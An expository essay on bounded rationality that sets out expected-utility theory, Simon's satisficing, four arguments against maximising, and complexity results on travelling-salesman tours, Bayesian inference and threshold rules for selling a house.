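# Bounded rationality and the case against outcome-maximising decision rules

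## What maximising asks of a decision-maker, and four arguments against it

Bounded rationality is rational choice by agents with limited information, time and computing capacity. The term also covers the study of such choice, which is now part of economics, psychology, philosophy and computer science. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics, introduced the concept in the 1950s. He was reacting to the usual picture of a rational person as someone who surveys every available option, foresees where each might lead, and takes the one with the best expected outcome.

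Nobody seriously doubts that real people fall short of that picture, but philosophers and economists disagree about what to conclude. Some think people should take the option with the best expected outcome and often fail to. Others think a rule so far beyond what people can do can't be the right one for them, at least in many of the decisions they care about most.

### Options, outcomes and expected utility

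A decision problem consists of options, which are the things an agent could do, and outcomes, which are the ways things might turn out, described as fully as matters to the agent. Each outcome has a probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is if the agent takes a given option, and a utility, a number for how good it is by the agent's own standards. Utility need not be monetary or selfish. As Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*, writers who treat utility as psychologically real now mostly take it to measure strength of desire, and a person can strongly desire somebody else's happiness.

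The expected utility of an option is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. For an option A with n possible outcomes:

EU(A) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

To maximise, or optimise, is to choose an available option with the highest expected utility. If two options tie for highest, either will do.

Suppose Ana has two job offers, one from an established firm and one from a start-up, and she cares about where the job will have taken her in three years.

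| Offer | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established firm | Promotion: utility 60, probability 0.9 | Redundancy: utility 20, probability 0.1 | 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 |
| Start-up | Company grows: utility 100, probability 0.5 | Company folds: utility 10, probability 0.5 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55 |

Ana should join the firm, but only by a narrow margin. If she puts the start-up's chance of growing at 52% instead of 50%, its expected utility rises to 56.8 and she should choose the start-up instead. The arithmetic is easy, but it's hard to see how Ana could tell a 50% chance from a 52% one.

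The table also leaves out most of what could matter to Ana. Thoma raises the same problem with her own example, a choice between staying at home and living on a boat for a year. She first considers only whether the boat is seaworthy, then admits that she would also care whether her money lasted and exactly how much she had. Ana presumably cares about her colleagues, her commute and whether her partner can find work nearby. Ten uncertain yes-or-no factors like these make 1,024 combinations, and Ana would need a probability and a utility for each combination under each job.

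### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows

Why multiply utilities by probabilities at all, and where do the utilities come from? The classic answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options that yield various prizes with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four axioms for such preferences:

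- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, it stays so when both are mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

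The theorem is that a person's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The assignment is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

The same entry shows how to measure a utility. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. An experimenter offers them a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusts the odds until they are indifferent between the gamble and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If they are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

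People have disputed all of the axioms to some degree. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument. Someone who would swap A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little cash for A ends up with A again and less money. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) reports that Gigerenzer and two colleagues found over 100 studies of people with intransitive preferences but no evidence that anyone had become a money pump. That is some reason to think the loss is rare in practice, though a defender of the axiom can reply that the preferences are incoherent even if nobody exploits them.

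The French economist Maurice Allais raised a more awkward problem for independence. One of 100 numbered tickets will win. In the first choice, a person can have $2,400 for certain or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 of the tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. In the second, one gamble pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the $2,500 gamble in the second. But the second choice is the first with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets on both sides, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain money to prefer the $2,400 gamble too. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse, so no utilities fit both.

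The theorem shows that people with suitably coherent preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility. It does not show that they calculate anything, which matters for the dispute over bounded rationality. Someone who had never heard of probability could satisfy the axioms. Thoma points out that many decision theorists regard utilities as just a convenient summary of preferences, and on that view a person whose preferences already meet the axioms only has to act on them. She adds that a person who can be represented as maximising expected utility can also be represented in other ways, so the theorem alone does not establish that the utilities match anything in the person's head.

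Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, which suits roulette, where the odds are known, better than choosing a career. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that both a utility function and a probability function can be derived from preferences that meet a longer list of axioms. The probability function is usually taken to represent what the person believes.

### Three meanings of "maximising"

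Writers use "maximise" in three different senses, and much of the argument about bounded rationality depends on which one they mean.

It can refer to a standard of rightness, which is what makes an act right or rational, whether or not anyone can use it while deciding. By this standard, Ana chooses rationally if she joins the firm, even if she did it because her mother told her to. It can also refer to a decision procedure, the steps an agent follows to reach a choice. Ana maximises in this sense only if she lists the outcomes, estimates the numbers and does the sum. Thoma makes nearly the same distinction between "normative" and "action-guiding" uses of the theory, and notes that someone could consistently accept the first and reject the second. Expected utility might be the right test of a choice but a bad method for making one, if most people are poor at estimating it and do better with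 a simpler method.

The third meaning is an "as if" description of behaviour, and it owes most to the economist Milton Friedman. He argued that expert billiard players' shots can be predicted well by supposing that they play as if they solved equations before each shot, even though they don't, and that economists may treat firms in the same way. On this approach, the fact that nobody performs the calculation is no objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* observes that describing an agent as behaving "as if" it maximises already concedes that it doesn't really do so.

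Bad predictions would count against an as-if theory, and Gigerenzer thinks there are plenty. He cites a 2014 review of fifty years of evidence in which D. Friedman (not Milton) and three other economists judged how well utility functions predict choices other than the ones used to fit them. They put this predictive power in the "poor-to-nonexistent range". If they are right, the as-if reading does poorly by its own test, but the finding doesn't count against maximising as a standard of rightness, because people can routinely fail to meet a correct standard.

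In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), Bell, Raiffa and Tversky drew a related distinction between three kinds of theory. A descriptive theory is about how people do decide, a normative theory is about how rational people should decide, and a prescriptive theory is about how one might help ordinary people to decide better. By ordinary people they meant normal adults who have never considered how they make decisions, or who have but still can't carry out the procedure they would like to follow.

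The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality uses arithmetic to illustrate the difference between normative, descriptive and prescriptive accounts. Peano's axioms are the normative standard because they define what counts as a correct answer about the natural numbers. A psychologist's account of how children add is descriptive. A school curriculum is prescriptive. It aims at answers that are correct by Peano's standard, but a curriculum made up of the axioms themselves would be terrible. The dispute is essentially about whether expected utility is the standard for human choice in the way that Peano's axioms are for arithmetic.

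### Simon's proposal and the later history of his term

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon described the task as "to replace the global rationality of economic man", by which he meant rationality that takes in the whole problem at once. He wanted to replace it with a kind of rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms actually have.

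Simon began by breaking the standard model into its parts: a set of alternatives, a set of possible outcomes, a pay-off for each outcome, and information about which outcomes each alternative may lead to, sometimes with probabilities. He then added a part the standard model lacks, the smaller set of alternatives that the agent actually considers. From these parts he built three "classical" rules. The first is to maximise expected utility, the second is to pick the alternative whose worst outcome is least bad, and the third applies when the agent knows exactly what each alternative will lead to.

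Simon thought these rules demanded a great deal of the chooser, who has to specify every possible outcome in advance, with no "unanticipated consequences", and attach a definite pay-off, or at least a range, to each. The pay-offs have to form one consistent ranking. The expected-utility rule also requires a definite probability for each outcome. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He relied on introspection and common experience, and had no experiments to report. He also conceded that the unconscious might turn out to be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind. He suggested that people simplify the problem, for example by looking for an option that is good enough, a method he later named satisficing.

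The paper is less radical than it can seem. Simon said he would assume the need for revision rather than argue for it. He also said that limits on computing capacity might enter a problem as constraints, just as an animal's top speed limits what it can do. This fits well with maximising, since it suggests finding the best choice that the constraints allow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Simon kept expected utility as the normative standard in his early writings.

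The phrase "bounded rationality" does not appear in Simon's 1955 paper. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) traces its first appearance to a 1957 book. Its meaning later shifted, and the psychologist Gigerenzer distinguishes three programmes that have developed around it.

Economists mostly took bounded rationality to mean optimising under constraints. The agent still maximises, but takes into account the money, time and effort spent on gathering information and thinking. Psychologists in the tradition of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, from the 1970s on, took it to mean something closer to irrationality, and compiled a catalogue of biases. In one famous example, people read a description of a woman named Linda that hints at feminist views. Most then judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true because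 every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman kept the standard theory as the norm and treated departures from it as people's errors.

Gigerenzer's group started the remaining programme, "ecological rationality", in the 1990s. It studies heuristics, which are simple decision procedures that ignore part of the available information, and the environments in which each one works. Simon had compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, and Gigerenzer takes from this that rationality depends on success in the world, not on internal consistency. He openly takes a side in this dispute, so his descriptions of the other two programmes are a rival's. His classification is still useful because the three programmes disagree about the norm itself. Constrained optimisers and students of bias both keep maximising as the test of a good choice, while Gigerenzer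 denies that the test applies to most important decisions.

### Four arguments against maximising

The case against maximising is really several cases, which writers often run together. They start from different limits and need different premises.

**The argument from inability** is the one that Simon's remarks most readily suggest.

1. A rule is correct for people only if they are able to follow it.
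2. People can follow the rule to maximise only if they can work out which option has the highest expected utility.
3. In choices of any complexity, they cannot work this out.
4. So the rule to maximise is not a correct rule for people in such choices.

Premise 1 is a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes this principle as a bridge between facts about an agent's limitations and claims about what the agent ought to do. The argument relies mainly on limits to computation rather than information. Chess players can see the whole board and know all the rules, but they still can't calculate the best move in most positions.

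**The argument from cost** applies even to someone who could do the calculation.

1. Working out the best option uses up time, effort and money.
2. These costs count, along with the benefits of choosing well.
3. Often the best option is better than one that is easy to find by less than it costs to identify.
4. So people in such cases should not work out the best option, and a rule that requires them to do so is mistaken.

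The limit here is the cost of using data and computing power. In an example from Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with Savage's theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He suspected that including the cost of thinking in the theory would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

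**The argument from performance** sets cost aside. Its claim is that trying to optimise can produce worse choices, even when the effort is free.

1. The right way to judge a method of choosing is by the results it gets in the environment where people use it.
2. Methods that try to optimise have to estimate many quantities from limited data, and errors in the estimates lead to bad choices.
3. In some environments, simple rules that ignore part of the data avoid enough of this error to get better results.
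4. So in those environments people should use the simple rules and not try to optimise.

This argument concerns decisions made with scarce or noisy data. Some of its best-known support comes from studies of prediction. The same entry reports work by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein in which counting the factors for and against an answer predicted new cases better than linear regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the best-fitting weight for each factor. Both methods had been trained on small samples.

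**The argument from unknown outcomes** is the most radical of the four because, if it is right, there is nothing to maximise in some decisions.

1. An option has an expected utility only if its possible outcomes can be listed and each given a utility and a probability.
2. In many important decisions, some of the relevant outcomes cannot be listed in advance, or cannot be given probabilities.
3. So in those decisions at least some options have no expected utility, and no option counts as the one with the highest.
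4. A rule cannot require people to choose a maximum that does not exist.
5. So the rule to maximise does not apply to those decisions.

Gigerenzer's examples include planning a war and bringing a new product to market. He distinguishes them from problems like chess, where a best move exists but nobody can compute it. With a new product, the list of things that might happen is incomplete, and more calculation does not complete it.

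## How far optimising lies beyond reach

The argument from inability depends on the factual claim that, in choices of any complexity, people cannot work out which option is best. In a footnote about chess in his 1955 paper, Simon made a rough count that bears on this claim.

### Simon's chess count

Simon took two positions from the middle of a chess game and considered the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. The rules allow about 10²⁴ ways of playing those moves. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 32 million years. Simon then tried choosing a move by a method he believed players use, and needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position.

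The method works backwards from the goal. White thinks of positions that are clearly won, picks a move that seems to lead to one, and checks Black's possible replies. If a reply spoils the plan, White drops the move and tries another. Examining 100 lines over sixteen moves means considering about 1.3 continuations per position, out of the 32 or so that the rules allow.

That figure of 32 also shows how little faster machines help exhaustive search. Looking one move further ahead takes 32 times as much work, and looking two moves further takes about 1,000 times as much. So a machine a thousand times faster can search only two moves further in the same time, one by each player, and a machine a million times faster can search only four moves further.

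The count is weaker evidence that players cannot optimise than it looks, though. Simon scored positions only as won, drawn or lost, so a move that wins against every reply is a best move, whatever happens in the other 10²⁴ lines. He noted that a player who finds such a move can be certain that more information would not improve the choice. People can therefore sometimes find the best option without looking at most of the others. But many positions offer no visible win, and in those the selective method cannot guarantee a best move. Computers have tabulated perfect play for endings with up to seven pieces, but nobody has worked out whether White can force a win from the starting position.

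### Problems that outgrow faster machines

Chess is one game with a fixed board size, so its difficulty might be unusual. Computer scientists ask more generally how the work of solving a type of problem grows as the problems get bigger.

Their standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits every place on a list once, given the distances between them. With n places there are (n − 1)!/2 possible routes. From a fixed starting point there are n − 1 choices for the next stop, n − 2 for the one after that, and so on. Multiplying these together counts every route twice, once in each direction, so the product is halved. Five places have 12 routes, ten have 181,440 and twenty have about 6 × 10¹⁶. A computer that checks a billion routes a second would need about two years for twenty places and about 140 trillion years for thirty.

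Much better methods exist than checking every route, but for every known method, the time needed in the worst cases grows faster than any fixed power of n. Theorists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The table shows why they draw the line there. The sizes in the middle column are arbitrary starting points.

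| How the work grows | Size solved in a given time | Size solved by a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1,000 | about 31,600 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | about 60 |
| Chess, n moves ahead (about 32ⁿ) | 16 | 18 |
| Checking every round trip, (n − 1)!/2 | 20 | 22 |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution. Finding the prime factors of a large number is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. The shortest-tour problem is NP-hard, so an efficient way to find the shortest tour would also provide an efficient way to factor large numbers, and much of the encryption on the internet relies on nobody being able to do that.

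Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has an efficient method, but nobody has proved it. On 3 December 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column described the question as still open, a few days after Anthropic and OpenAI published computer-checked proofs of a related algebraic statement, VP ≠ VNP. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that calculating the permanent, a certain sum of products of the numbers in a square table, takes more additions and multiplications than any polynomial allows. But a program that only has to find a short route doesn't need to calculate anything of that kind, so the result doesn't settle whether P and NP are different.

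Another recent result makes "hard" a vaguer word than it used to be. The exponential time hypothesis was a widely used assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of conditions on on-off switches can all hold together. The assumption was that the worst cases take time that grows exponentially with the number of switches. OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it in October 2026, and The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that hundreds of studies had relied on it. The new algorithms still don't run in polynomial time. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates growth between polynomial and exponential with 2 raised to the square root of n, though the actual algorithms have different bounds. This function grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ but eventually overtakes every fixed power of n. If work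 grew at that rate, a machine a thousand times faster could go from 2,500 switches to 3,600, whereas with 2ⁿ growth it could go only from 50 to 60. We can therefore infer little about how long any particular case will take from a proof that a problem is NP-hard.

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, that perfect play in a version of chess on n-by-n boards takes time that grows exponentially with n.

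### Working out the probabilities

Maximising expected utility requires probabilities as well as a way of searching through options, and calculating the probabilities can be just as hard as the search. With ten uncertain yes-or-no factors, Ana had 1,024 combinations to consider for each job, and with forty she would have about a trillion.

A Bayesian network avoids listing them all. It is a diagram in which arrows connect each factor to the factors that directly influence it, with a small table of probabilities for each. If no factor depends directly on more than three others, eight probabilities per factor are enough, or 320 for all forty. Ana could conceivably write those down, but she would generally still have to use them to calculate the probability she wants, such as the chance of promotion given what she has already found out about the firm. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this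 calculation is NP-hard for Bayesian networks in general, though it is easy for some networks, including those whose arrows form a simple tree.

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, brings the problem closer to everyday decisions. Liu's decision-maker knows exactly how the evidence came about but has no table of how likely it is in each state of the world. A drug regulator, for instance, may understand how a trial selected its patients and how the laboratory ran its tests, and still need a long calculation to get from the test result to the probability that the drug is unsafe. Liu keeps the options, utilities and initial probabilities few and fixed, so that none of them can cause the difficulty.

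If P and NP differ, no efficient method can always choose the option with the highest expected utility unless one option is best in every state, in which case the evidence is not needed to make the choice. A weaker assumption than P and NP differing would also be enough for this result.

The proof turns a known hard problem into a choice between two options. The problem is to decide whether more than half of the possible settings of a long logical formula's variables make it true. Liu constructs a source of evidence such that, after a particular signal, the probabilities fall on one side of the tipping point between the options if the answer is yes, and on the other side if it is no. Anyone who could always pick the better option could therefore solve the problem. Ana's decision also had a tipping point, at a chance of about 51.1% that the start-up grows. Liu's cases are hard because the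 probabilities can lie extremely close to the tipping point, and because the method has to succeed after every possible signal, even an obscure one. The construction needs only two possible signals, so the difficulty does not come from the amount of evidence.

### Tours of 80,000 stops

All of these results are about worst cases. If P and NP differ, no efficient method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but most of the instances anyone cares about could still be manageable. Liu makes the same qualification and adds that particular sources of evidence may have structure that makes the best choice easy to compute.

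The travelling salesman problem is the best illustration, because mathematicians have kept solving bigger examples of it. Grötschel and Holland give 318 cities as the largest tour solved to optimality by 1980. In 2001 a team of four solved one with 15,112 places in Germany, using 22.6 years of computer time spread over 110 processors, according to the University of Waterloo's *Solution of a 15,112-city TSP*. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2008) proved that a tour was the shortest possible in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, and it appears to be the largest proven tour by number of stops.

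A slightly smaller tour from 2025 is a more realistic problem. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes a round trip based on a table of 3,361,795,003 walking times, one for each pair of bars. Walking it without stopping would take 178 days. The number of possible routes has more than 367,000 digits, so the program could not have checked them all.

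Instead it relied on lower bounds. Programs of this kind start by solving an easier version of the problem, in which a "tour" may, for example, use half of one road and half of another. Loosening the rules cannot lengthen the best answer, so no real tour can be shorter than the result. The program then adds conditions that every real tour satisfies, which pushes the bound up. When this stops raising the bound, the program splits the problem in two, with one part for tours that use a certain road and the other for tours that avoid it. Once the bound for a part reaches the length of a known tour, the program can discard that part. For the Korean bars, the University of Waterloo reports a search tree of size 2,121 and 44 years of processor time, used over three months. Simon's chess player also ignores nearly all the possibilities, but does so on a hunch, whereas the program proves that none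 of the tours it discards is better than the best one it has.

People can find the best option without being able to prove that it is the best. On 18 March 2003 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528. They established that Helsgaun's was the shortest only in May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of processing, according to Eurasia Review. For fourteen months, nobody could have known that the tour was the best, though from June 2003 they could have known that its length was within a hundredth of one per cent of the shortest possible.

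Near-optimal answers of this sort are possible even for very large problems. In *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, a forum thread that geeknews started, a commenter quotes a result for a tour of 1,331,906,450 stars. The tour is at most 1.0038 times as long as the shortest possible one, so even a perfect planner could shorten it by less than 0.4%.

### When approximation is hard too

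Being unable to find the best answer hardly matters when people can settle for one that is nearly the best. But for some problems, an answer guaranteed to be nearly the best is as hard to find as the best one.

Near-shortest tours are easier to find on ordinary maps, because going directly from one place to another is never longer than going via a third. When distances obey that rule, efficient methods can guarantee a tour no more than 50% longer than the shortest. Sartaj Sahni and Teofilo Gonzalez proved in 1976 that, when distances need not obey it, no efficient method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest unless P = NP.

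The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a road network with n towns allows a round trip through every town once. Each existing road is given a length of 1, and an imaginary road of length 1,000 × n joins every two towns that have no road between them. If a round trip on real roads exists, its length is n, and any tour that uses an imaginary road is more than 1,000 times as long. A method that always found a tour within 1,000 times the shortest length would therefore find a real round trip whenever one existed, which would solve the original problem. The same argument works for any number larger than 1,000.

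Estimating probabilities can be just as hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to estimate a probability in a Bayesian network to within any fixed margin smaller than 0.5. A constant guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, and no known efficient method can guarantee a smaller error in the worst case.

Liu proves something similar about choices. Suppose the drug regulator's utilities are as follows:

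| | Drug is safe | Drug is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | 1 |
| Reject | 4 | 5 |

A regulator who rejects every drug without reading the file gets at least 40% of the best available expected utility, whatever the file contains. Liu's theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee even 41% after every possible piece of evidence. The 40% figure depends on where the utility scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. A different zero would change the percentage, but as long as all the utilities are positive, there would still be no efficient method that guarantees more than the best policy of ignoring the evidence.

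Liu also gives a method for people who will accept a weaker guarantee, that of doing well on average, when there are not too many possible signals. They simulate the process that generates the evidence many times for each state, count how often each signal turns up, and choose as if those frequencies were the true probabilities. With enough runs, this very probably gets close to the best average result, but going from a guarantee of 90% of the optimum to one of 99% takes about a hundred times as many runs. If the number of possible signals is extremely large, then on standard assumptions there are again cases in which no efficient method can guarantee to do better than ignoring the evidence.

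These are also worst-case results, so the same reply applies to them. But they do show that weakening the rule from "maximise" to "aim for nearly the best" doesn't make it workable for every problem. Whether a good approximation is available depends on the type of problem, and often on the details of the case.

### A bet on a remote digit of π

In every example so far, the decision-maker has all the information needed but does not know everything that follows from it. The length of the shortest tour follows from the table of distances, and Ana's chance of promotion follows from her 320 probabilities. Philosophers call knowing all such consequences "logical omniscience", and standard decision theory assumes that decision-makers have it.

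Savage's bet on π illustrates the assumption. Suppose Ana can pay $2 for a ticket that pays $10 if the billionth decimal digit of π is a 7. She has no idea what the digit is, so she gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of one tenth, values the ticket at $1 and declines. That seems sensible, but it violates the theory. The definition of π fixes the digit, so the statement that it is a 7 is either a mathematical truth or a falsehood. The axioms of probability, as Savage understood them, give every mathematical truth a probability of 1 and every mathematical falsehood a probability of 0. The ticket is therefore worth either $10 or nothing, and to comply fully with the theory Ana has to work out which.

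The billionth digit of π can be calculated, since computers have calculated more than 100 trillion digits, and Savage's own complaint was about the cost of the calculation. But the axioms apply equally to the digit in position 10¹⁰⁰, which no computer that anyone could build would ever reach. Even with unlimited computing power, agents cannot always follow the policy of disbelieving any claim that is logically inconsistent with the evidence, unless they are already logically omniscient (Kelly and Schulte 1995, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

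Several people have tried to repair the theory. The statistician I. J. Good imagined an accomplice who knows the digit but doesn't reveal enough for Ana to deduce it. Ana can then be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows, but this "trick" is criticised in the encyclopedia for changing the subject of her uncertainty from π to another person. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane keep logical omniscience as the ideal and measure how far a person's probabilities fall short of it. Their approach is useful for comparing imperfect reasoners, but using it means accepting that the ideal is out of reach.

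A more promising idea, at least for Ana, is to count a possibility as open until she has determined that it conflicts with what she knows. All ten digits then stay open until she does the calculation, and it is coherent for her to give each a probability of one tenth. The drawback is that coherence then depends on how much thinking a person has done. According to the encyclopedia, avoiding the paradox that Savage feared is also a formidable challenge.

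### Where people are unable to optimise

The argument's third premise, that people cannot work out the best option in choices of any complexity, is false as a general claim. A delivery round with 12 stops has about 20 million possible routes, which is far too many for the driver to compare in her head, but her phone can do it easily.

Gigerenzer holds that optimisation is impossible in intractable situations, which he defines as those where neither humans nor computers can compute the best course of action. This is true by definition, but proving that a type of problem is NP-hard does not show that any particular case of it is intractable in this sense. For example, mathematicians found the optimal tour of Korean bars, although that type of problem is NP-hard.

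The evidence does support a narrower premise. For some types of problem, including shortest tours, Bayesian networks and choices based on evidence that is hard to interpret, no efficient method finds the best option in every case, assuming that P and NP differ. The assumption isn't needed for chess on ever larger boards. For some of these types, no efficient method can even guarantee a good approximation. If "ought" implies "can", this is a difficulty for a rule that tells people to calculate the best option in every decision they face, but not when the problem is small enough to solve exactly, as it is for the driver with 12 stops.

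Unaided people are much more limited than any of this suggests, for reasons that have little to do with complexity theory. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers is easy by the theorists' standard, but hardly anyone could do it in their head. Such limits are common, but how far they extend depends on whether the person has a pencil, a phone or three months on a cluster of computers.

Ana's choice between two jobs is computationally easy. Even with ten uncertain factors, a laptop could multiply and add up the 1,024 combinations for each job in a fraction of a second. Her difficulty is that she doesn't know what numbers to put in, and more computing power wouldn't help with that.

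## Satisficing as a way of searching and as a standard of choice

Simon would have advised someone in Ana's position to look for a job that is good enough instead of trying to work out which is best. He meant this as a way of searching when people are short of time, data or computing power. Some philosophers have since made a stronger claim, that a good-enough choice is right even when the chooser knows of a better one and could have it just as easily. Both ideas are called satisficing, but people's limits support the first better than the second.

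### Simon's model

Simon began by simplifying the pay-offs. The standard model gives every outcome its own utility, but a satisficer only sorts outcomes into satisfactory (1) and unsatisfactory (0). His example was a homeowner in the 1950s who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The dividing line is the aspiration level, a term psychologists already used. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces it to German research from 1931.

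The agent then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Ana's outcomes had utilities of 60 and 20 at the established firm, and 100 and 10 at the start-up. If her aspiration level is 20, the established firm passes and the start-up fails, and she can tell this without knowing any probabilities. If her level is 50, both fail. In a 1953 draft of his paper, Simon also listed looser rules, such as accepting an option if its expected pay-off reaches the aspiration level, or if the chance of falling short is small enough. Those rules might let Ana take the start-up, but they need probabilities she doesn't have.

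Options often turn up one at a time, and a satisficer saves effort mostly by taking the first satisfactory one. If one option in ten is satisfactory and they come in random order, the satisficer will examine about ten on average, whether there are a thousand options or a billion. An optimiser with no other information has to examine them all. The saving disappears when satisfactory options are very rare. For example, a delivery planner who will only accept a tour within a few metres of the shortest has a problem about as hard as finding the shortest. Simon similarly noted that his method for chess is manageable only if a fair share of the winning positions are clearly winning.

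If no option meets the aspiration level, the agent can lower the level until one does. Simon proposed, as a "vague principle", that the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. The agent can also keep the level where it is and look for more options, and Simon called an agent more persistent the more it does this. He gave students and friends a business problem in which one choice promised either a very large profit or ruin. They were extremely reluctant to choose from his list and tried to invent safer alternatives.

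An agent can also set a separate acceptable level for each thing that matters. Simon mentions someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. To maximise, that person has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth, whereas a satisficer only has to decide what would be acceptable for each factor.

According to Artinger and colleagues, Simon later thought "best so far" summed up his idea better than "good enough". The phrase fits a search with a fixed threshold, because every option before the accepted one fell short of that threshold. It doesn't always fit when the threshold drops. A homeowner who refuses $260,000 on Monday, then loses heart and accepts $251,000 on Tuesday, has not taken the best offer so far.

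### Selling a house

Simon considered the objection that a homeowner who would settle for $16,000 would still rather have $25,000, and he gave two replies. The first is that the two-valued scale may be a decent approximation if money above a certain amount makes little difference to the seller. The second, more interesting reply is that the seller may never get to choose between the two prices. If offers come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, a threshold is enough to make each decision.

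In an appendix, he gave a general method for finding the best threshold. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a seller gets one offer a day, each equally likely to be anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and buyers who are refused don't come back. The seller is about to move abroad and will have to accept the last offer.

We work backwards from the last day. With one offer still to come, waiting is worth $250,000, the average offer. So on the day before the last, the seller should accept any offer above $250,000 and refuse any below it.

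One day earlier, two offers are still to come. There is a 50% chance that the next one will be above $250,000, in which case the seller will take it and get $275,000 on average. Otherwise the seller will refuse it and get $250,000 on average from the last offer. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × $275,000 + 0.5 × $250,000 = $262,500, which is the lowest offer the seller should accept that day.

When three offers remain, the next has a 37.5% chance of beating $262,500, and offers above that amount average $281,250. The value of waiting is 0.375 × $281,250 + 0.625 × $262,500, or about $269,531.

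| Offers still to come | Value of waiting, and so the lowest offer to accept today |
|---|---|
| 0 | Accept anything |
| 1 | $250,000 |
| 2 | $262,500 |
| 3 | $269,531 |
| 10 | $286,110 |

The same step works for any number of days. Let v be the value of waiting, measured as a fraction of the way from $200,000 to $300,000. The next offer beats v with probability 1 − v, and then averages (1 + v)/2. Otherwise, with probability v, the seller is left with v. With one more offer to come, waiting is therefore worth

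(1 − v) × (1 + v)/2 + v × v = (1 + v²)/2

Starting from v = 0.5, this gives 0.625, then 0.695, and so on down the table.

Simon concluded from his calculation that a threshold set in this way is itself maximising. With three offers still to come, the seller would accept $270,000 as readily as $299,000, yet no other way of responding to the offers has a higher expected sale price. The threshold also falls as the days go by, much as an aspiration level does, but it falls because fewer offers remain, and would fall even if the seller felt no disappointment. Using a threshold is therefore no evidence that someone has given up on the best expected outcome.

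He also notes that a seller can follow a threshold without knowing any probabilities. To set the best threshold, though, the seller needs "virtually complete information" about how likely each offer is on each future day, and few sellers have anything close to that.

How much this matters depends on how far wrong they are. With three offers to come, the best thresholds bring in $269,531 on average. A seller who ignores the table and holds out for $260,000 until the last day averages $269,200, only about $330 less. Holding out for $295,000 averages about $254,600, and taking the first offer averages $250,000. So a rough idea of the market is nearly as good as complete information, but a seller needs at least that. If offers really range from $150,000 to $250,000 and the seller uses the thresholds in the table, no offer will reach them, and the seller will end up with the last one, which averages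 $200,000. Thresholds suited to the real range would have averaged $219,531.

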